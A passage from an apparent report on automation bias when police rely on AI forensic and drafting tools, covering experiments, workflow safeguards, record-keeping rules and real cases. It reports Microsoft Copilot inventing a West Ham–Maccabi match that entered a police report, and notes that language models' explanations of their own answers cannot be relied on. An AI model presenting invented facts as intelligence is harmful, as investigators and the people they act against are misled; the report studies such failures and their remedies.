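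In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one 3.9% of the time, and members of the public did so 9.0% of the time. These percentages include rounds where the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates when the advice was wrong were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The difference in over-reliance may be larger still, because only people who start with the right answer can be led away from it. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, and the public gave up about 35%.

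Military training is one possible reason for the gap, but the cadets also came from a single selective academy in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries in 2022. Cadets were also better at the task, which gave them firmer grounds for rejecting bad advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, so skill at the task probably doesn't explain all of it.

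Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that distrust of AI was much more common than automation bias. This comparison is doubtful. The number of rounds they analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the "rejections" seem to include people who kept an answer that the AI agreed with.

Before each recommendation, participants learned whether the adviser had completed extensive testing or was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds after advice from a tested source and 4.6% after advice from one still being tested. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often, in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds respectively. A short statement about whether software has been tested may therefore affect some users and not others.

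### Are online participants the problem?

Most experiments on explanations pay online workers small sums for decisions that affect nobody. The automation bias they find may mostly reflect a lack of interest, and a detective working on a real assault might be more careful.

Some evidence supports this. Rewards affected over-reliance in the maze experiments, some of Mehrotra and colleagues' lay participants admitted accepting answers to save effort, and cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did.

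But people also follow wrong suggestions in their own profession. Dror and colleagues found an effect among fingerprint examiners doing normal casework, where carelessness could have had real consequences. Rosbach and colleagues' 7% is in line with an earlier review of medical studies, in which clinicians gave up correct judgments after wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. A separate analysis of medical experiments found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

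Online participants are not always careless. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, most opened every document when doing so took only a click. Lack of interest probably makes over-reliance more common in online studies, but cannot account for all of it.

Studies of specialists may also be a poor guide to detectives, because specialists can check the evidence themselves. Pathologists can examine the tissue and fingerprint examiners can compare the prints, but a detective can't read the structure of a video file. Detectives have a professional's reasons to be careful, but their technical knowledge is closer to that of a lay person answering one of Kim and colleagues' difficult questions. They could over-rely on the system more often than specialists do, even if they try just as hard.

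### When an explanation helps

Explanations seem most likely to reduce over-reliance when readers can check them against something they can see or already know, and doing so takes much less work than solving the problem themselves. A marked route through a maze meets both conditions. So does a population figure that contradicts the answer it accompanies, although many people will still miss the contradiction. An explanation that readers cannot check gives them another reason to accept the answer without helping them notice if it is wrong.

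In the bar case, that favours telling the detective about the gap in the library and the date of the phone's latest update over describing the order of the atoms. This prediction comes from experiments on mazes and factual questions and still needs testing with detectives.

The experiments above leave a gap exactly where a police force would need evidence:

| Experiment | Participants | Wrong advice with known answers | Compared with and without explanations |
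|---|---|---|---|
| Dror and colleagues | 23 fingerprint examiners | Yes | No |
| Selten and colleagues | 124 police officers | No | Yes |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 12 retired officers, 180 lay people | Answers assigned by the researchers | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 people online | Yes | Yes |
| Warren and colleagues | 208 people online | Yes | Yes |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology staff | Yes | No |
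| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Yes | No |
| Daish and colleagues | 48 people online | Yes | Yes |

None of these experiments gave working investigators wrong advice on cases with known answers and compared their decisions with and without an explanation. Only Dror and colleagues tested people during real casework.

A large police force could run the missing experiment. If detectives accept 50% of wrong results when shown no explanation, the force would need about 170 decisions on wrong results in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%. That would take at least 34 detectives per group if each judged five wrong results among many right ones, and probably closer to 60, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

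## Changing the workflow to reduce over-reliance

Explanations seldom stop people from accepting a wrong result, so a police force may gain more by changing when detectives see the result and what they can do about it. The changes below all take time, and some also lead people to reject good advice.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Prison officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to assess how likely inmates are to reoffend. The program gives its assessment first and the official then confirms or modifies it, so an official can do the job without ever forming an independent opinion. Officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time, even though about two in ten of the inmates it rates as high risk reoffend (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*).

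Cognitive forcing designs make users think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from safety-critical fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. The study's 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. In the three forcing designs, participants either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it. For comparison, some saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and others worked without AI.

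| When the AI was wrong | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong advice | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people with no AI still did far better on questions where the advice was wrong. Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the advice was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that forcing reduces reliance on correct advice.

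This loss grows as the system improves. If the same rates held for a system that is wrong once in 20 cases, then in every 1,000 cases forcing would add about 10 right answers where the advice was wrong and lose about 48 where it was right. Forcing would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong result did at least about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for a result that could discredit a witness, but not for one used to sort holiday videos by date.

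People also tend to dislike being slowed down. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the advice was wrong, participants did better with designs they liked and trusted less. But the average differences in ratings were small. Participants rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them. However, they used the designs for only about 15 minutes, and a detective who has to wait 30 seconds for every file may soon start reading email during the wait. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, notes that forcing has made automation bias worse in some studies.

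Results since then have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Some of the plans contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if a step changed. The assumptions group missed fewer errors than the other group, but neither differed significantly from people who got no questions. After adjustment for individual differences, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than people who got no questions. The choice of question seems to matter, but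 this experiment doesn't settle which question to ask.

### What happens to the first answer

Agudo and colleagues found that having people judge a case before they see an AI's assessment may not protect them from wrong advice. They asked 150 people to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system that contradicted the statements in the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% gave the answer that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group saw the wrong assessment and could revise their answers, their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the assessment from the start. Few people in either group adopted the AI's answer outright, but many chose "medium probability of guilt". In a second experiment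 with 260 people, answering first again made no clear difference to accuracy once people had seen the wrong advice.

Experts may instead rely on AI too little. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with AI help, and eight of them had to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings. When the AI disagreed, these eight changed their answer only about 5% of the time. The reported accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, judged against the majority opinion of other radiologists. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found, in an experiment with 27 people, that those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after accounting for who was right.

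Investigators who answer before seeing the software's advice can become committed to their first answer or abandon it as soon as the advice appears. A police force can reduce both problems by saving the first answer and having someone else resolve any conflict with the software. Agudo and colleagues similarly recommend that a third party make the final decision on disagreements.

The detective also has to be able to answer the question. Asking "Has someone edited this file?" invites a guess, which the detective may then defend. A better prompt is "What do you know about where this clip came from, and what would you do next if you had no software?"

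### Controlling the order of information

The detective's opinion of the witness can also influence the examiner. Linear sequential unmasking controls what examiners learn and when. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, examiners study the trace from the crime scene and record its features before they see anything from the suspect. They may then revise their notes only within limits, and they document each change. *Biased and Biasing* links the FBI laboratory's greater use of this approach to its earlier misidentification of Brandon Mayfield, when examiners reasoned backwards from his fingerprint to the one from the scene.

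An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, examiners start with the evidence itself and then receive other relevant information, beginning with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For the bar clip, the examiner would first list the atoms and metadata, then compare the file with recordings from the same model of phone, then learn how the clip supposedly reached the police, and finally see the software's conclusion. The examiner would never learn that the detective distrusts the witness, because that has no bearing on the file.

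Context can affect even what examiners find. *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* (Bastian) reports an experiment by Dror and Sunde in which 53 digital forensic examiners analysed the same evidence file. Some received information suggesting the suspect was guilty or innocent. Those who had reason to think the suspect innocent noticed fewer traces. Nobody found all 11 traces the researchers were looking for, although finding them took only basic skills.

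A software score can have a similar effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a photograph of an offender with three candidates. All three were innocent, but 74% of participants picked one. They thought candidates with higher scores looked more like the offender, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a fingerprint service that is considering hiding such scores and shuffling its candidate lists. Shuffling would remove examiners' reason to favour the top of the list, but they would also lose a useful guide to where the match probably is.

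These experiments show that context and scores can bias people, but did not test whether sequential unmasking improves accuracy. The procedure needs someone to hold back information, which is difficult in an office where the detective and the examiner share a desk. It suits examiners much better than detectives, who have to know the case. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a recent review, finds it unclear how investigators could apply the expanded version of the procedure at crime scenes, where they may need background information to work at all.

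### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Cognitive forcing delays the recommendation, but the explanation still covers only the machine's choice. Tim Miller makes this criticism in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) and proposes an alternative called evaluative AI. The user considers several hypotheses, and the system provides evidence for and against each one without recommending any. For the bar clip, it might show this:

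| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited the clip | The structure matches files from an editing program | The witness denies editing it | The copy still on the phone |
| The phone's new software writes files this way | The witness updated the phone a week earlier | No known recording confirms it | New recordings from the same phone |
| A messaging app rebuilt the file | Apps often rebuild files | The witness says it came straight from the phone | How the witness sent and saved it |

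The last column is the most useful to a detective, who can't weigh the technical evidence but can ask to see the phone. The first column is the main weakness because, like the arguments described earlier, it contains only what somebody thought to include. The choice and order of the evidence can also steer the reader towards one answer, even without a recommendation.

The experimental support is thin. In the word puzzles described earlier, Benk and Miller's hypothesis-driven system did not clearly shift people's threshold or improve their accuracy, and it was slow. However, its users improved the most between the practice and test rounds at telling real themes from false ones. This improvement may matter more in a job that people do for years than in a 35-minute experiment.

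Showing people the system's two best answers is simpler, but it may not protect them in the same way. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), this raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. In another test, people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. This avoided the imbalance, but on questions the AI got right, people were 25 points less accurate than when they saw its two best answers.

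A recommendation is also valuable when the software is much better than the user at the task, as it probably is at reading file structures. Without the recommendation, a detective could end up guessing instead of using a mostly reliable answer. Evaluative AI therefore seems better suited to examiners, or to the parts of a case that detectives can investigate themselves.

### Letting the system refer the case

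A system can also abstain, giving no conclusion and sending the file to an examiner. This protects detectives from errors they have little chance of catching.

Suppose the software would be wrong on 60 of 1,000 clips. It abstains on 200 clips, including 40 of those 60, and refers them to examiners, who get them all right. If detectives accept 65% of wrong results, they would accept 13 errors, compared with 39 if the software never abstained. Detectives might become less careful because the remaining results are more reliable, but even if they accepted every result, only 20 errors would get through.

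This change requires 200 examinations, including 160 of clips that the software would have got right. A force that can do only 100 should probably start with the clips that could discredit a witness or decide a charge. If the queue is six months long, detectives will be tempted to find another program that gives an answer.

The benefit depends on the system abstaining in the right cases, which for the bar clip means applying the coverage rule described earlier. The message to the detective also needs careful wording, because "could not authenticate" may sound like an accusation. "We have no recordings from this version of the phone's software" makes clear that the gap is in the library. The message should not add that the file "looks edited", since that would give the detective the advice the system was meant to withhold.

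### Making it easy to object

People may let an error pass because reporting it is more work than accepting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online participants. Each participant checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half only had to flag wrong figures, while the other half also had to enter the correct ones.

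Participants who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work did not reduce overall accuracy, but it made people more willing to accept the AI's figures, which is a problem where missing an error is more serious than rejecting a correct figure.

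Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and another correct them. In police work, a detective should be able to mark a result as doubtful with one click, and an examiner can work out later which program made the file. If the force wants written reasons for rejecting a result, it should ask for equally long reasons for accepting one, or it will discourage objections.

A small bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, but participants with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics rejected more correct figures. A force that lets only its keenest users review the software is therefore likely to let more errors through.

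### Training with seeded errors

To train airport security screeners, software regularly inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags and, after the screener responds, reveals that the item was fictional. This gives screeners practice with threats they would otherwise almost never see. Detectives similarly get little practice at spotting an AI system's errors, because a good system is rarely wrong and the truth about a case may emerge months later or never.

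Airport practice shows that an organisation can build seeded cases into routine work. But it is only indirect evidence about over-reliance, because detectives have to doubt a conclusion drawn from evidence they cannot read, rather than look for a weapon in an image as screeners do.

Seeing errors may not be enough to make people more careful. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half the participants first saw three wrong figures and the other half saw three correct ones, but this made no clear difference to how well they judged the next seven. Feedback may help more. Benk and Miller gave every group feedback in the practice round, and every group was better at recognising real themes in the test round. But without a group that received no feedback, the improvement may have come from practice alone. People who received a plain recommendation, or one with an explanation, also began to accept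 themes on less evidence.

Training should concentrate on errors that detectives can catch. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A detective can learn to notice that a result relies on recordings older than the phone's last update, or that a summary leaves out a message quoted elsewhere in the file. Practice with atom names is unlikely to turn a detective into an examiner, so the software or a referral has to deal with errors that require an examiner's knowledge.

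After each seeded case, the trainer should show the detective the clue that revealed the error. Detectives also need feedback on correct results, or they may learn to reject more results whether or not they are correct. Trainers should set some cases aside for testing, because a detective may remember an error from training without having learned to spot new ones.

### A second opinion

Many laboratories have a second examiner check the first one's conclusion. This check is weaker if the second examiner knows that conclusion. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes the only study of this question in firearms examination. In that study, the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first result. The effect was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. A reviewer who almost never disagrees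 cannot catch many mistakes, although more disagreement does not by itself mean more accuracy.

Even blind review lets some errors through. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that a second, independent examination would contradict 81% of decisions that wrongly excluded a true match. In the other 19%, the second examiner would make the same mistake. For a video file, two examiners who use the same outdated library are likely to agree for the same bad reason, so at least one should make new recordings.

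Asking a second AI system is cheaper but carries the same risk. An AI system can reinforce people's errors as well as cause them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. When one system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall.

A language model that reviews another tool's work may also need its instructions in a different form than a person would. In an early trial, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat facts about 30 pairs of code samples. It judged 11 pairs correctly, but only five or six when it received the same facts as a checklist, because it tended to call code safe after working through the list. The trial was small, but a laboratory should test such a reviewer before counting it as a safeguard.

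Blind review takes roughly as much examiner time as the original work, so most forces can do it only for serious cases and a random sample of the rest.

### A procedure for the bar clip

The steps below combine these measures. Nobody has tested the combination, so a force should try it on closed cases first and measure its effect on both kinds of error.

1. **Write a first note.** Before opening the software, the detective records who sent the clip, how it arrived, what it appears to show and what to do next if no analysis were available. "I can't tell whether it is genuine" is an acceptable answer. The detective saves the note before going on, and the force may later have to disclose it.
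2. **Ask the witness the same questions every time.** Which phone and app recorded the clip? When did the phone last update? Has the clip passed through a messaging app or an editor? Is the original still on the phone? Asking before the result appears keeps the questions from sounding like an accusation, and asks the phone's owner to preserve the original while it still exists.
3. **Check coverage before drawing a conclusion.** The software compares the phone, system version and route with its reference library. If it has too few suitable originals, it abstains and refers the file.
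4. **Show the hypotheses, then the result.** If coverage is adequate, the detective first sees the possible explanations and what to check for each. The software then gives its conclusion, with the strength of the evidence and the known gaps.
5. **Choose what to do.** The detective can use the result as a lead, make another inquiry or send the file to an examiner. Each choice takes one click.
6. **Refer the cases that matter.** The file goes to an examiner if the result conflicts with the first note, if it could discredit a witness or if someone plans to use it in court. The software also refers a random sample of accepted results.
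7. **Examine the file blind.** The examiner receives the file, the make and model of the phone, its system version and a neutral question. The software's result and the detective's opinion stay hidden until the examiner has recorded a conclusion. The examiner documents any later change.
8. **Resolve disagreements and report back.** If the examiner and the software disagree, a second examiner looks at the file without knowing either answer. The detective learns the outcome, and the laboratory adds the file to its training cases if the truth becomes clear.

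In the bar case, the witness would mention at step 2 that the phone had updated a week before the fight. At step 3, the software would find no originals from version 8 and abstain, so the detective would never read "strong support" for editing. The examiner would record a few new videos on the same model, find the same order of atoms in them, and report that the structure gives no reason to suspect an edit, though the detective would still have to find out whether the fight was real.

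When time is short, the force should keep the coverage check, the questions about the phone and the rule that nobody treats a witness as a liar on the software's result alone. The first note can be one sentence. The table of hypotheses and the second examiner can wait, unless the result is about to support an arrest or a charge. If the clip suggests that someone is in immediate danger, the detective should act on that possibility and authenticate the file afterwards.

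## Records, disclosure and responsibility in real cases

The detective with the bar clip is fictional, but police forces have already acted on wrong output from AI systems. The best-documented British case concerns a football match, and finding the error took no technical knowledge.

### The match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city's safety advisory group, which advises on large events, had to consider whether away fans could attend, and it relied heavily on West Midlands Police. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reviewed the police evidence as chief inspector of constabulary. MPs published their own findings in the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

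- **1 October 2025:** An officer spoke by video with Dutch police about violence around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer threw away the handwritten notes after turning them into an email.
- **7 October:** Police briefed the group orally. Cooke found no serious inaccuracy in the main briefing.
- **10 October:** The group's chair had asked for a clearer rationale for keeping away fans out. The officer in overall command replied with a letter that contained false claims about Amsterdam. Some of its material came from an AI search.
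- **16 October:** The group advised the club to give Maccabi fans no tickets.
- **24 October:** After public criticism, the group met again to consider the risk afresh. Police gave it a written report that mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had invented the match.
- **1 December:** The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the error came from "social media scraping" and not from AI.
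- **6 January 2026:** Guildford told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search.
- **12 January:** Guildford wrote to correct this and named Copilot.

The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because the group made that decision eight days before it received the report. But the letter with the other AI-derived material came before the decision. Copilot was not the only source of error. Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the report, including a claim that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers. Their commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption".

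Several people could have caught the invented match. The person who ran the search or the commander who compiled the report could have looked up West Ham's past fixtures. The force had an intelligence unit to validate such material, but some of the report bypassed it, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the real match did not help prepare the report. Members of the advisory group could have questioned the claims. Guildford had five weeks between the two hearings to find out where the invented match came from, and others in the force knew by the second hearing. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford did not intentionally mislead MPs, but criticised his lack of curiosity.

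Checking the sentence about West Ham would have taken almost no effort, so lack of skill does not explain the failure. Cooke blames confirmation bias, since the force already expected trouble from Maccabi's fans. Another likely reason is that the report did not identify Copilot as the source of the sentence, so it looked like the rest of the intelligence.

In August, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. The staff member is alleged to have taken false information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether any of the five had a case to answer.

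### Arrests after face recognition matches

Face recognition software compares a photograph of a suspect with a database and returns the people who look most similar. Even when it works as intended, it can return an innocent lookalike.

*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology* (Yu and Wessler, April 2026) names 14 people whom US police wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. By September, at least 16 cases were known, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* (2026). These counts are not error rates, because they leave out searches that caused no harm and any wrongful arrests that remain unknown. Kimberlee Williams, for example, was added to the list nearly five years after her arrest.

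The details below come mostly from lawsuits and from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Williams and Robert Dillon, so the police may dispute some of them.

| Person arrested | What police relied on | What they failed to check or take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Kimberlee Williams, 2021, six months in jail | The match and detectives' own comparison of the photographs | Whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, had been in Maryland; the name on a fraudulent cheque |
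| Robert Dillon, 2024, one night in jail | The match and a witness who picked Dillon's photograph | A report that the suspect was a "regular" at a restaurant five hours from Dillon's home; a number-plate search that found no sign of Dillon's car nearby |
| Angela Lipps, 2025, over five months in jail | The match alone | Records that placed Lipps in Tennessee during thefts in North Dakota; a neck tattoo that the suspect lacked |

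Detectives in two of these cases sought confirmation, but their checks were not independent of the software. If the software picks someone because they resemble the suspect, a witness is likely to pick the same person from a line-up of less similar faces. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups. The same resemblance can mislead a detective who compares the two photographs. Travel records, DNA and tattoos are better checks, because the software did not use them to select the person.

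Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that local and state policies already barred officers from relying on a match alone. According to the lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the match for Lipps and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Another force used the same match to obtain a warrant. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes wrongful arrests in Florida to police who treated possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of as leads.

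A specific rule may work better than a general warning. Under a legal settlement, Detroit officers can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar law. A supervisor can check compliance by asking what other evidence there is.

### Derbyshire and the pause on court documents

In June 2026, Derbyshire Constabulary announced a criminal investigation into an officer suspected of perverting the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in several cases. Police had made no arrests at that point, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026).

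Unnamed sources quoted in Irish Legal News' *England* allege that the officer, a detective, used a chatbot to write victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. The detective allegedly asked it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to favour charging the suspect. Prosecutors are in contact with defence lawyers, and a review of several rape convictions is under way. The published accounts mention no charges resulting from these allegations.

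The IOPC (2026) is separately investigating whether a Derbyshire detective used Copilot to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions. The force had authorised Copilot for drafting and summarising, on condition that nobody entered operational, sensitive or personal data. The detective allegedly entered operational and personal data.

The alleged conduct differs from the West Midlands error. If a detective tells a chatbot to make a case look strong, every sentence it writes may be accurate, but the selection and emphasis may mislead the prosecutor. A colleague who checks the finished document for false statements would miss this problem, but the detective's instruction to the chatbot would reveal it.

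Also in June, Alex Murray, head of the national centre Police.AI, told police forces in England and Wales to stop using generative AI for court statements and similar work. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* describes an order to forces across both countries, while Police Professional and Irish Legal News describe instructions to some forces. Murray wanted accuracy "beyond reasonable doubt" before police used such tools in criminal justice, but he still supported using AI to search CCTV and review child abuse material.

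The pause concerns documents for court, so it might not have covered the West Midlands report, which went to a council advisory group. It also appears to be temporary. Thorne reports in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that Police.AI is developing its own tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027.

### What the case file should record

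Guildford gave MPs two wrong accounts of where the invented match came from. A saved copy of the search, attached to the report, would have quickly shown its source. Thorne lists what a defence lawyer might ask about AI in a case: what information the system received, what it produced, whether anyone checked every claim against the original evidence, and what people added, removed or changed.

Seven entries would answer those questions and also show whether the investigator over-relied on the system. For the bar clip, before anyone noticed the gap in the library, they might read:

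| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System and version | Authentication software 5.2, reference library of 3 March, standard settings. Language model and its version, if one wrote the text |
| Input | The clip, identified by its hash (a code calculated from the file's contents). The full instruction to the model. No case notes |
| Full output | "Strong support that the file is not camera original", with all scores and warnings |
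| Explanation shown | The order of the atoms, the extra atom, and the comparison with 40 originals |
| Checks made | Asked the witness about updates: the phone updated a week before the fight. Not checked: new recordings from the same phone |
| Changes by the user | Deleted "the witness probably trimmed the clip" because no finding supports it |
| View before the advice | "Came by email from the witness. I can't tell whether it is genuine. I would ask to see the phone" |

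The software should save the first four entries automatically. This matters most for language models, because they may not give the same answer again and, as Thorne points out, their own explanations of how they reached the first answer can't be relied on.

The detective has to write the other three entries, and the one on checks is the easiest to do badly. "Reviewed by an officer" could be true even if the officer only read the text and found it plausible, whereas "Compared with West Ham's fixture list" names a source that others can consult. Listing what nobody checked is just as useful, because it gives an examiner or defence lawyer a place to start. The detective's earlier view is useful only if they saved it before seeing the result.

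A log alone would not have stopped the West Midlands error, because senior officers read the report and not the search history. Each statement from an AI system therefore needs a label that stays with it when people copy it into another document. Somebody can remove the label after confirming the statement from an original source and recording that source.

The record must also reach the defence. In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose material that could reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. US prosecutors have a similar constitutional duty to disclose favourable evidence. If detectives never write down a face match, prosecutors can easily fail to disclose it. Yu and Wessler accuse Maryland police of concealing from the court that they had relied on face recognition, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition Match*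 (2026) makes a similar accusation about evidence in Dillon's favour. Automatic logging makes it harder to leave things out, provided detectives use the force's own system and not a chatbot on a personal account.

Full records take up storage and contain sensitive data, and an autonomous agent may take hundreds of steps to examine one phone. A force can store the complete log separately and put only the outputs that influenced a decision in the main file. It should not delete the rest of the log, since the defence may want to know which searches the agent never ran.

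### What the rules require

**The EU AI Act** has the most detailed rules on oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stay aware of the risk of automation bias, which it names explicitly. The high-risk list includes systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, so software that authenticates videos would probably count as high-risk. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

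For identification by face recognition, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027. Buyers therefore can't assume that a product on sale today complies.

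**Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707** would apply the test for expert opinions to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. The court would consider, among other things, whether the method is reliable and whether it was reliable as used in the case. A prosecutor could not avoid that test by submitting only the software's printout. Public comment closed in February 2026, and under the normal timetable for federal rules the proposal could not take effect before December 2027. The rule would not have helped Lipps, because the federal evidence rules do not govern applications for arrest warrants and prosecutors dropped the charges before any trial.

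**The Forensic Science Regulator's code** has had statutory force in England and Wales since October 2023. It requires forensic units to validate the methods they use for the activities it covers before using them in casework. Courts can take a breach of the code into account, but a breach does not automatically exclude the evidence. The code applies to defined forensic activities, so it would cover much laboratory work on digital evidence but not a staff member's search for football intelligence.

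**The presumption that computers work correctly** is a common-law rule in England and Wales under which courts assume that a computer was operating properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The rule contributed to the wrongful convictions of hundreds of people who ran Post Office branches and could not prove that the accounting software was faulty. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming the rule in early 2025, but it was still in place at the start of 2026. An expert system can operate properly and still reach a wrong conclusion. The software in the bar case worked as its designers intended, but it was wrong because its library was out of date. To show that, a defendant needs the version and coverage records, which the police or the vendor hold.

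**US state laws** deal mainly with AI that drafts police reports, often from body-camera recordings. Since May 2025, Utah has required these reports to include a notice and a certificate that the author checked them for accuracy. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, and to record who used the AI and which recordings it used. These laws probably don't cover a report that an officer typed unaided but based on a wrong face match.

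Connecticut has been more cautious. Mahony reports in *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software* that the state's chief prosecutor imposed a moratorium on AI-written criminal reports while agencies test the software. Critics cite a Utah report in which an officer "turned into a frog" because the body camera had picked up a Disney film playing nearby. Public defenders had proposed that officers sign every page and that agencies keep all drafts.

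Britain has no law specifically on police use of AI, London Assembly member Marina Ahmad noted in November, according to LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*. The Law Gazette reports that after a trial judge halted a rape case because the complainant had used AI to prepare for court, the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling and called on police chiefs, prosecutors and the criminal rules committee to regulate AI in criminal proceedings.

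None of the rules described here requires investigators to record their own view before they see the software's advice. A police force that wants to know whether its detectives over-rely on the software will have to add that requirement itself.

### Is a named human enough?

Most official guidance makes one person answerable for the AI's output. The courts service in England and Wales advises that a human must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output, according to Luck's *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately*. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for police chiefs in Massachusetts, says the officer, not the software, "is the one who testifies."

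This approach makes sense because a court can cross-examine an officer but not a language model, and an officer who expects to be cross-examined has a reason to check the model's output. It also stops a police force from blaming its tools. The real cases support the approach, since someone with no knowledge of AI could have found the errors by checking a fixture list, a tattoo or a bank record.

Critics reply that a signature means little if the signer cannot assess the output. The detective with the bar clip could read the whole explanation, find nothing wrong and honestly sign that it was reviewed. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, notes that the police in the Lipps case do not know how the software reached its result. Ahmad warns that new officers who leave evidence work to AI may never learn to recognise its mistakes. Even officers who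 have that skill may stop using it, and Atstupenas himself expects scrutiny to fade after dozens of accurate reports.

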